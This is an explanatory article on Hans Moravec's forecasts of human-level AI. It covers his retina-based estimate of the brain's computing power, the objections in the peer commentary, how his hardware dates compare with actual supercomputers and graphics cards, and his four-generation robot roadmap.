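# Hans Moravec's forecasts of human-level AI and robots

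## The brain estimate and the argument from computing power to intelligence

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is a roboticist who began forecasting in the 1970s when machines would match human intelligence. At Stanford University he worked on the Stanford Cart, a camera-equipped robot that a large computer steered remotely through obstacle courses. In 1980 he joined the new Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. He presented his forecasts to general readers in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). In both he estimated how much computing power it would take to do the work of a human brain, then predicted when that much power would become affordable.

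Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he described an instruction as a very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers and storing the result in memory. Robotics researchers of the 1970s and 1980s used computers of about 1 MIPS. Moravec's best-known estimate of the brain's computing power is 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second.

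### From the retina to the brain

Nobody can measure the brain's computing power directly, so Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose function programmers had already reproduced. He chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye. Physiologists understand it unusually well, and it detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs do. The comparison let him estimate roughly how many computer instructions it takes to do the work of a given amount of nervous tissue.

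The fullest version of the sum comes from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying signals about one small patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten whole images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

1,000,000 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

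The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

In the *Scientific American* article, Moravec redid the scaling by weight. He put the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 gram and the brain at 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as heavy, and rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, not for a cell-by-cell simulation of the brain. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec granted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second.

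The brain estimate in *Mind Children* was ten times lower than the one in the 1998 paper. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) restated it as ten trillion computations per second, or ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, based on a billion per second for the retina, about the power of one Cray 2. Moravec never changed the retina figure, but he did change how he scaled it up to the whole brain. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explained that he had first scaled by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This explanation does not quite fit his own numbers. Ten trillion is 10,000 times the retina figure, but the neuron counts in the 1998 paper (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) are only 1,000 times apart and would give one trillion. Scaling the same retina figure by neuron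 count and by volume therefore gives brain estimates a hundredfold apart.

The journal that carried the 1998 paper also published criticism of it, with Moravec's replies, as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, because it is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. He also preferred to scale from retina to brain by counting neurons, which gave him a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, and concluded that 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This is backwards, since his ratio gives a lower figure than Moravec's. A separate calculation of his did give a higher figure, 10 billion MIPS. It assumed 100 million cortical columns (clusters of about 100 neurons) joined by 10^14 links, each carrying 100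 spikes a second, with one instruction per spike.

Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same material and energy, so volume should track computation better than cell count does. He would not count spikes, because what matters is the end result and "not the fuss in doing it". He accepted that relying on the retina could skew his estimate. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have forced evolution to pack it unusually densely, making the estimate too high, or may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use, making it too low. Paul Hughes argued that structures called microtubules inside each neuron could raise the figure at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had measured the retina's output as a whole, which already includes whatever its cells do internally.

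That answer is sound for the retina but weaker for the other 99.999% of the brain. Roger Penrose, reviewing *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, had already complained that too little was known about the brain's various parts for such extrapolations to carry much weight. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, surveyed several estimation methods for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations per second plausible and thought 10^15 more likely than not to be enough. Moravec's two published figures, 10^13 and 10^14, fall in that range, although Carlsmith gave retina-based estimates less weight than those based on the brain's cellular mechanisms.

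### Power, price and working machines

A computer that reaches the brain estimate is human-equivalent hardware. The phrase describes its speed only: such a machine might have no software that makes it intelligent. A date attached to Moravec's name can therefore refer to any of three events:

- the most powerful supercomputers reach the brain estimate;
- a cheap computer reaches it, which for Moravec in 1998 meant one costing about $1,000;
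- somebody builds a machine that does what a person can do.

Moravec gave separate dates for when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power, when cheap computers would, and when a working human-level machine would arrive. A hardware date means little without the computer's price. In 1998 he thought the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain estimate and would pass it within a decade. He attached little importance to this, arguing that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to produce one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He cared more about when cheap computers would reach the estimate, which he expected in the 2020s.

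To get from the brain estimate to an arrival date he needed four premises:

1. The brain estimate is roughly right.
2. Computing keeps getting cheaper at something like its past rate.
3. The ability of AI programs follows the computing power available to them.
4. AI researchers get only affordable machines, so the power that matters is power per dollar.

The falling price of computing was the least disputed part of Moravec's argument at the time. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who had supervised Moravec's doctorate, read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for its publisher. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy 1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

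In the peer commentary, David Villa challenged the premise about affordable machines. He asked why the twenty million dollars should not be spent, if only to prove that human-level intelligence was possible. If that sum came close to achieving it, he argued, thirty or forty million might go beyond it, and the resulting machines could design cheaper and better ones. Moravec answered that the project would really cost at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody with such money saw anything in AI comparable to the atomic bomb, which had turned atomic physics from an oddball interest into a national priority. He added that the computing power available increases only in proportion to the money spent, but exponentially over time. This was a judgement about what funders would pay for, so it could prove wrong if they changed their minds, even if the technology stayed the same.

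The remaining claim, that ability follows computing power, is the most important of the four. Without it, the date when hardware matches the brain gives no basis for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

### The evidence that ability follows power

In *Power and Presence*, a preview of a chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". His most detailed support came from his own field, computer vision, where he matched tasks to the computing power programs needed to do them in real time.

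| Power | What a vision program can do | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Early robot vision |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey-scale patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow roads | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense surroundings coarsely in three dimensions | Stereo vision programs, his own among them |
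| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Demonstrations that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The table's thresholds are approximate. Moravec reported in *Rise of the Robots* that Navlab V ran on a 25-MIPS laptop, a quarter of the power listed in the table, when it steered itself for more than 95 percent of a drive from Washington to San Diego in 1995. The 10,000-MIPS entry is converted from slow runs on less powerful computers. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS machine would finish in under four seconds. Moravec found the same progression in reading machines. Programs that could read most printed text appeared around 1990, as ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples appeared after computers passed 100 MIPS.

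A sceptic can object that a table like this cannot show whether faster computers or better programming caused the progress, since programmers gained experience and better methods while their computers got faster. Moravec's history of AI hardware partly answers this objection, because it describes thirty years in which AI researchers gained experience but their computers got hardly any faster. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Budgets shrank and the number of researchers grew, so AI groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By Moravec's figures, the price of a typical AI computer fell from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. He wrote that the field stagnated over those decades. After 1990 prices could fall no further and power rose,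 to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Within a few years machines were transcribing speech and driving across the country.

Chess was a contrasting case because computer makers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from a beginner's rating in 1956 to world-champion level in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Moravec attributed this progress to a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer uses about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, but only when playing chess.

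Deep Blue's three million MIPS is 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he took this as support for the estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the power, 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible. The long rise in computer chess ratings is much better evidence, but for a different claim, that ability increases with computing power, and it comes from a game in which searching more positions directly produces better moves.

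### Whose computers set the pace?

In the peer commentary, Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later an economist known for his work on the future, asked whose computing power was supposed to matter. If it was the median researcher's, funders could speed up AI enormously by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the most powerful machine available to anyone in the field, Moravec had to show that this maximum had also stayed flat until 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before then.

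Moravec replied that several AI laboratories had received the CM-2 and that he had used one himself. Its thousands of small processors communicated so slowly that in 1992, after half a dozen attempts, he got no more than about 40 MIPS out of it for his robot program, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. As for firing people, he said that concentrating all the equipment at 1% of sites would have given each a hundred times more power, a lead of about seven years, but the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that even after such a cut, the surviving sites would come out well ahead.

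When pressed further, Moravec built a small model. He supposed that a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that computing power per dollar doubles yearly, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach that level in year 20. A team of 125 with eight times the power each could reach it in year 17, and ten people with supercomputers in year 14. He did not believe the last case, because ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model was therefore incomplete, because it needed to include how many trials the job takes and how the rate of successful trials depends on both people and machines.

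Moravec had started from a general rule that AI improves as fast as its hardware, but here he narrowed this to a claim about conditions in 1998: "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI." He agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if computing power suddenly became abundant.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. He said many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they saw that computing power was the limit there. They had instead picked problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew, and faster machines need not help with those. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought, since most of it is unconscious and needs vast processing as well as vast knowledge. That explains why he thought their programs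 fell short but, as Hanson noted at once, not why knowledge should accumulate as fast as hardware improves. Moravec eventually answered that he expected a robot industry to pay for the experiments and data gathering, because robots, unlike office computers, must do the hard parts themselves.

Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and delivered little. He said that intelligence required the right structure as well as speed. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse, whose brain is a thousandth the size of a human's, to reach human intelligence, and that the computers of AI's lean decades had been a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. His reply shows that intelligence requires enough computing power, but it doesn't answer Duch's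 objection that power alone is not enough.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) disputed the link between computing power and intelligence. He thought that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough, and also that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the power. He still allowed that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. In 2020 Carlsmith pointed out that training a machine-learning system takes far more computing than running it afterwards, so hardware fast enough to run a human-level program may be nowhere near enough to produce one. Moravec's brain estimate covers only running the program, but his 1998 paper partly anticipated the problem. It imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's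 own computer, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that if ability does not follow computing power, some particular skill of people or animals will one day prove to be beyond robots whose computers are powerful enough to match a whole brain. Researchers would then have to work out what brains have that computers lack, and he saw no evidence yet of any such missing ingredient. He set no time limit, so a defender can always answer that programmers need a few more years. But his argument can be tested before human-equivalent hardware exists, because he expected robots to match one animal after another as their computers grew more powerful. The only result he could report in 1999 was for insects. Commercial robots with about 10 MIPS followed wires under the floor much as ants follow scent trails, and coped about as badly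 when their path was blocked.

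## When affordable computers would match the brain

Moravec published his two main sets of hardware dates ten years apart, using different estimates of the brain's computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), he put it at 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In the 1998 paper, he raised the estimate to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s and home computers before 2030.

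So the target grew tenfold and the date for a home computer barely moved. The reason was that he thought computing was getting cheaper faster than before. Going from $10 million to $1,000 takes about 13 halvings of price, so the 1988 dates, twenty years apart, allow 18 months for each. By 1998 he believed that computers were doubling in power every year. (In his 2004 account Moravec misremembered the 1988 price as $10,000. At 18 months per halving, that slip is worth five years.)

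### The 1998 extrapolation

Moravec supported the 1998 date with a graph and did not write out the sum, but his figures are enough to reconstruct it. He put the power available to an AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings:

finishing year = 1998 + 17.6 × (years per doubling)

| Time per doubling | Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998 | Starting from a 1999 iBook, per $1,000 |
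|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2015 | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2026 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2035 |

Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate". By his own account, that rate was a doubling every year, which would put their arrival in 2015. His published date fits the 1980s rate of a doubling every 18 months much better. He used yearly doubling in his exchange with Hanson, however, where a 100-MIPS workstation became human-equivalent in year 20. In the same discussion, he told David Villa that he was working "patiently towards AI around 2020".

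The starting figure is also uncertain. The 500 MIPS is the speed of the computers that AI researchers used, which Moravec said in *Power and Presence* cost a few thousand dollars. The table's right-hand column uses a machine with a known price. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec reported that Apple's new iBook laptop cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, or a little over 300 MIPS per $1,000. Starting from this lower figure makes every date about two years later.

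An independent study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), also found that computer performance had doubled less often than once a year. Performance had grown by an average of 55 percent a year since 1940, which is a doubling every 19 months. At that rate, the two starting points give dates of about 2026 and 2028.

Errors in the brain estimate change the forecast date fairly little. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power as Moravec thought, computers would need 3.3 more doublings, which take five years at 18 months each. Anders Sandberg's figure of 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's, would add ten years. The forecast depends more on the doubling trend continuing, and in 1998 many engineers doubted that it would.

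Moravec had heard such doubts in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across and experienced engineers listed reasons why they could shrink no further. The industry then sped up. He expected existing methods to last another decade and to yield chips of over 100,000 MIPS. After that, he hoped components exploiting quantum interference would take over and perhaps speed up progress. Those components never took over. Chipmakers kept shrinking ordinary transistors, and much of the later growth came from graphics chips, which run thousands of simple calculations at once.

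### Did Moravec predict human-level AI by 2010?

The 2010 date in *Mind Children* has become Moravec's best-known failed forecast, largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) contains an imaginary dialogue in which a character named Moravec announces that "in 2010 or thereabouts, we shall achieve strong AI". The character's reason is that supercomputers will by then match the brain, which he says performs 10 trillion operations per second. The blogger Scott Alexander repeated the claim as historical fact in an essay reproduced on a wiki page, *Hans Moravec*.

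Several people objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the attribution uncharitable and probably a misreading. He traced it to the sentence in *Mind Children* that gives the two prices. In that sentence, Moravec forecasts when the computing power for "a humanlike computer" would be available if "this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century". Christiano's impression was that Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

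In the same thread, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reported that page 68 of the book has the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Another reader had taken this as a date for intelligent machines. Kokotajlo, after skimming the book, took it as the date when a personal computer would have human-equivalent power. The heading alone doesn't show which reading is right, but 2028 is close to the 2030 date for the $1,000 machine, which supports his. Two pages later, Moravec described "the robot who will work alongside us in half a century", which would reason far better than a person and see and move about as well as one.

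The clearest arrival date, 2038, comes from the book's opening line, which Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." The objectors were right that Moravec gave 2010 as a hardware date, for a machine costing $10 million. Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that Moravec might have updated a wrong argument by 1998, after ten more years had passed. But Moravec's date for a cheap human-equivalent computer was about 2030 in both works.

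The confusion is older than Yudkowsky's dialogue. Atkins (1999), in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Hans Moravec*, quoted a contributor who had noticed that Moravec now expected human-level machines by 2040. The contributor compared this with the 2010 and 2030 hardware dates and concluded that Moravec had "pushed out the achievement of AI by ten to thirty years". But the new date differed by about two years from the one in the book's opening line.

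Yudkowsky's main objection was that the timing of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that human-level AI will arrive when affordable computers match the brain, whether they expect that in 2010 or 2030.

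Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while human labour in AI had grown by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, answered that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year. She asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware.

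Christiano commissioned experiments that used chess to compare the contributions of hardware and software. Modern algorithms would have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more by that test. But software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs gained too little from extra computing power. Faster hardware was therefore most useful to people who kept writing programs that could use it.

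### The forecasts against real hardware

Supercomputers advanced faster than Moravec forecast. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that ran at 10.28 trillion operations per second. TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, placed it third. According to R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003), it cost $5.2 million. That was about half the $10 million Moravec had forecast, and the machine was ready with six years to spare. A footnote in Yudkowsky's dialogue dates this milestone to 2008, five years too late. The date may come from a mix-up with the first machine to sustain a thousand trillion operations per second, which appeared in 2008.

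The largest machines were faster still. Japan's Earth Simulator reached about 36 trillion operations per second in 2002, and IBM's BlueGene/L passed 100 trillion in 2005, well within the decade Moravec allowed in 1998. TOP500 (2026) lists the current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 million trillion operations per second. That is about 22,000 times Moravec's 1998 brain estimate. These figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than his comparison requires.

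His $1,000 forecasts are harder to judge. The best data cover graphics cards, which most people who run AI at home now use. Ponce, in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, plotted figures from the research group Epoch AI in 2024 dollars. In 2008, $1,000 bought roughly half a trillion 32-bit operations per second, and in 2022 it bought over 50 trillion. At a steady growth rate, the figure would have passed 10 trillion in about 2017. So if a graphics card counts as a personal computer, his 1988 forecast came true more than a decade early.

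It is less clear whether affordable computers have reached the 1998 target of 100 trillion. According to the hardware site CraftRigs, Nvidia's RTX 5070 Ti, launched in 2025 at about $750, performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is just under 60 trillion per $1,000, short of the target. But $1,000 in 1998 had the buying power of about $1,900 in 2024. If Moravec's budget rises with inflation, the best card of 2022 already came very close to 100 trillion.

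The result also depends on how many bits each number uses. Adding two ten-digit numbers, Moravec's example of an instruction, takes 34 bits, so 32-bit arithmetic is the nearest match. Much AI software now runs on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which can take only 256 or 16 values, and chips handle these much faster. To account for this, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 trillion of these "bit-operations" per second, so $1,000 bought 175 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 350 trillion 4-bit ones. Measured in 8-bit operations, computing power per dollar reached Moravec's target around the start of 2024.

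Moravec's own reasoning supports counting the shorter numbers. He had refused to count nerve impulses as "fuss", and if an 8-bit program gives equally good answers, the extra bits are fuss too. But in other ways the comparison is too generous:

- Nobody sells a $1,000 slice of a data-centre chip.
- The graphics-card prices leave out the rest of the computer.
- The speeds are theoretical peaks, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out for the same series, while Moravec took his MIPS from benchmark programs. Virginia Tech's machine achieved 58 percent of its peak.

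A strict test would require a complete computer that costs $1,000 in today's money and sustains 100 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Present machines fall short by a factor of perhaps three to six. The price of computing power has lately been halving about every two years, so machines may still fall short in 2030.

In the 1998 peer commentary, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen pointed out that Moravec was assuming a general-purpose computer, and suggested that cheap reprogrammable chips might reach human-equivalent power much sooner. Moravec agreed that specialised hardware, such as graphics chips, sometimes helped, but thought the advantage "may be fleeting". That advantage has lasted more than 25 years, and without graphics chips his forecast would look much worse, because the main processor in a $1,000 computer is still more than ten times too slow.

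The switch to graphics chips also makes his claim of yearly doubling look more accurate than it is. The thousandfold gain from 500 MIPS in 1998 to half a trillion operations per second in 2008 matches that pace, but it compares a general-purpose processor running real programs with the peak speed of a graphics card. Among graphics cards, computing power per dollar rose a hundredfold in the fourteen years to 2022, whereas yearly doubling would have multiplied it by 16,000.

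### The missing memory

The 1998 paper also set a target for memory, which people quote much less often. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. Sandberg thought one byte per synapse agreed with experience from modelling neurons. The total also fit a rule Moravec had noticed in the history of computing, that well-balanced machines have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS and so take about a second to run through all of it.

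Home computers fall far short of this target. The RTX 5080, a graphics card in the $1,000 class, has 16 gigabytes of memory, according to CraftRigs. Moravec's figure of 100 terabytes is more than 6,000 times larger. Disks are far cheaper per byte, but a home computer would need hours or days, rather than a second, to read 100 terabytes from them. Memory has also improved more slowly than processing speed, a gap engineers call the memory wall, according to the electronics site ALLPCB.

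Moravec allowed for exceptions to his rule, noting that audio and video processors have many MIPS for each megabyte. Graphics cards are processors of that kind. The memory shortfall may not matter for AI, since one byte per synapse was a guess about how the brain stores information, and useful programs run in far less memory. But by the measures in his forecast, a cheap machine in 2026 has roughly the speed of a brain and a tiny fraction of its memory.

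### AI did not wait for cheap machines

The date when a $1,000 computer would match the brain mattered only if AI researchers had to use cheap machines. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable," Moravec wrote in 1998. This described the previous decades well and remained true for some years afterwards. BlueGene/L passed his estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, but nobody used it to try to build an artificial human.

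Companies now train the leading AI models on some of the largest computers in existence, and AI is drawing hardware away from the scientific work for which Moravec thought supercomputers would be reserved. Only 27 new machines entered the TOP500 list in November 2026, the fewest in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*, linked the record low to demand from AI companies. Weng Binkai (翁彬凯, 2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, cited an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computers now have the power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, two-thirds of Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain, so these computers together match roughly ten million brains by his estimate. Five American companies controlled about 71 percent of this computing power at the end of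 2025.

Moravec told Hanson that "Maybe Microsoft or someone else" would decide to give its researchers much more computing power, but he expected this to speed up the work only somewhat. He also told Villa that market forces might one day produce investment "dwarfing any government program". He was right about the scale of private investment, but chatbots and other software attracted it, not the mass-market household robots he had expected.

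New abilities tend to appear first on very expensive machines and become cheap afterwards, whereas Moravec expected them to appear once the computing they needed was cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress of language models on difficult benchmarks had depended on using costlier models, and that the price of any given level of performance then fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's figures imply that a dollar buys about one and a half times as much chip performance each year, so most of that fall must come from something other than hardware, such as better software or lower profit margins.

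If developers will pay for the largest machines, human-level AI could appear before $1,000 computers match the brain, so the forecast would tend to be too late. The $1,000 date is still relevant to how soon many people could afford to run such a system or put one in a robot.

Moravec came closest to present practice in his 1998 paper, where he predicted that factory supercomputers would do the robots' learning for them. He based the idea on the speech-recognition programs of the day, which developers trained over months or years and delivered to customers "fully educated". Each robot would likewise receive "efficient programs and arrays of settings". AI companies now work in much the same way. They train a model once on a huge cluster, then copy the resulting billions of numerical settings, called weights, onto as many smaller machines as they need. Moravec guessed that the factory computer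 might be a thousand times as powerful as the robot's, which was too low, since the largest training clusters hold more than a hundred thousand chips.

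## Four generations of robots, from lizard to human

Moravec expected human-level intelligence to arrive inside a robot, at the end of a long series of commercial products. He called these products universal robots, meaning mass-produced mobile machines that owners could program for almost any simple chore, much as one computer runs many kinds of software. He described four generations of them in *Rise of the Robots*.

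| Generation | Expected | Power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 5,000 | Lizard | Runs a fixed program for each chore |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns from rewards and penalties |
| Third | 2030 | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearses in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million | Human | Reasons abstractly |

The article dates only the lizard and human stages. The ten-year steps between them come from the book *Robot*. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of the book for applied mathematicians, gives the intervals as perhaps ten years. *Redundancy Has Its Virtues* (Platt, 1998), a notice in *Wired*, reports that robots would start deciding by "internal ruminations" around 2030 and show most human attributes after 2040. The article and the book give slightly different power figures. *Download Robot* (Walker, 1999) likens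 3 million MIPS to a monkey's mind, while the article gives 5 million. The difference is less than one doubling of computing power, too little to affect the dates.

### One chore, four robots

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec explained the early stages using the example of a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen and bangs its elbow while chopping the meat.

A lizard-level robot would follow a list of instructions in order. If its elbow hit a cabinet once, it would hit the cabinet every time. The owner would have to find the robot another place to work or ask the software company for a fix. Moravec said this robot would have "the personality of a washing machine", but it would have to cross rough ground, climb stairs, find objects and handle most of them.

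A mouse-level robot has several ways of doing each step. For example, it can chop with its right hand or its left. Each option has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly the robot favours it. "Pain" programs detect trouble such as collisions and lower the weights of the robot's most recent actions. "Pleasure" programs raise them when a job goes efficiently or the batteries are well charged. After enough collisions, the robot switches hands. Its owner could also slowly teach it new tasks by saying "good" or "bad". AI researchers call this reinforcement learning. Its drawback is that the robot has to hit the cabinet each time it learns something about it.

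A monkey-level robot avoids most of those collisions by first cooking the dish many times in simulation. When its simulated elbow hits the cabinet, the weights change as they would after a real collision, so by the time the robot starts the real cooking, it has already learned to use its other hand. Afterwards it can replay the job and try variations.

The hard part is building the simulation. A robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen sees only surfaces, so it needs prior knowledge of what cupboards probably contain and how hard to turn a tap. Moravec thought this would take thousands of programmers and robots sent out to gather experience. The simulation would also cover people. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, the robot could consult its model of its owner and reply that the owner likes candlelit dinners.

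Moravec did not extend the elbow example to the last generation, but his description suggests how it would continue. The monkey-level robot has learned only that chopping with its right hand goes badly in this kitchen. A human-level robot could work out a general rule, such as always chopping on the side with a clear arm's length of space, and apply it in kitchens it had never rehearsed in. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) compared this kind of thinking to Herbert Gelernter's 1959 geometry program, which checked a statement against a diagram before trying to prove it in general. The robot would use its simulated kitchen as the diagram.

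Reasoning came last in this scheme even though computers could already reason. Moravec complained that reasoning programs did not understand the symbols they used. A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Such programs also could not use the large amount of noisy data from a camera. A good simulator would turn that data into simple facts that a program could reason about, such as that the knife is on the counter. In 1991 he expected the AI industry to keep improving reasoning separately, until its programs were "quite superhuman" by the 2030s. Joining them to a robot's simulator would then produce a machine with most human abilities.

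### Why a generation would take a decade

The first of Moravec's two grounds for his timing was the growth of computing power. The human-level robot needs 20,000 times the power of the lizard-level one, or 14.3 doublings. Spread over thirty years, that is one doubling every 25 months, much slower than the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s. Case noted that a graph in *Robot* shows $1,000 computers reaching 100 million MIPS in about 2020. Moravec therefore allowed about twenty years between human-equivalent hardware and a human-level robot.

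He expected robots to sell during those years, starting with a camera-studded "navigation head" for existing forklifts and floor scrubbers. Profits and experience from that would lead to $1,000 home vacuum cleaners, then to larger machines with arms, and each success would pay for the next. To sell, the robots had to be very reliable. In Moravec's experience, customers sent back machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but they tolerated a failure after six months without one.

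Moravec also argued from a parallel with evolution. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he compared the largest nervous systems of each era with the memories of large computers.

| Neurons in the largest nervous systems | Years ago | Similar number of bits in computer memory |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | 570 million | 1940 |
| 100,000 | 470 million | 1955 |
| A few million | 370 million | 1965 |
| Several hundred million (small mammals) | 220 million | 1985 |
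| 20 billion | 30 million | 2000 |
| 100 billion | Present | 2005 (expected) |

Computers covered 570 million years of evolution in 65 years, which makes them about nine million times faster. Moravec rounded this to ten million. The ratio varies from about 6 million to 13 million between neighbouring rows of the table. The table also leaves out the dinosaurs, which had several billion neurons while the mammals around them had far fewer.

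Moravec acknowledged that matching one neuron to one bit is arbitrary. A different match would move all the computer dates together without changing the rate of progress. Taken literally, the table implies that the computers of 2005 would have human-sized minds. It can therefore help estimate how fast machines are advancing, but deciding which animal they have matched requires a separate judgment.

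Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, chose the guppy. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as capable as a guppy's came perhaps 200 million years later. Robots, he wrote, had covered similar ground in about 20 years:

200 million years ÷ 20 years = 10 million years of evolution per year of robotics

350 million years remaining ÷ 10 million = 35 years

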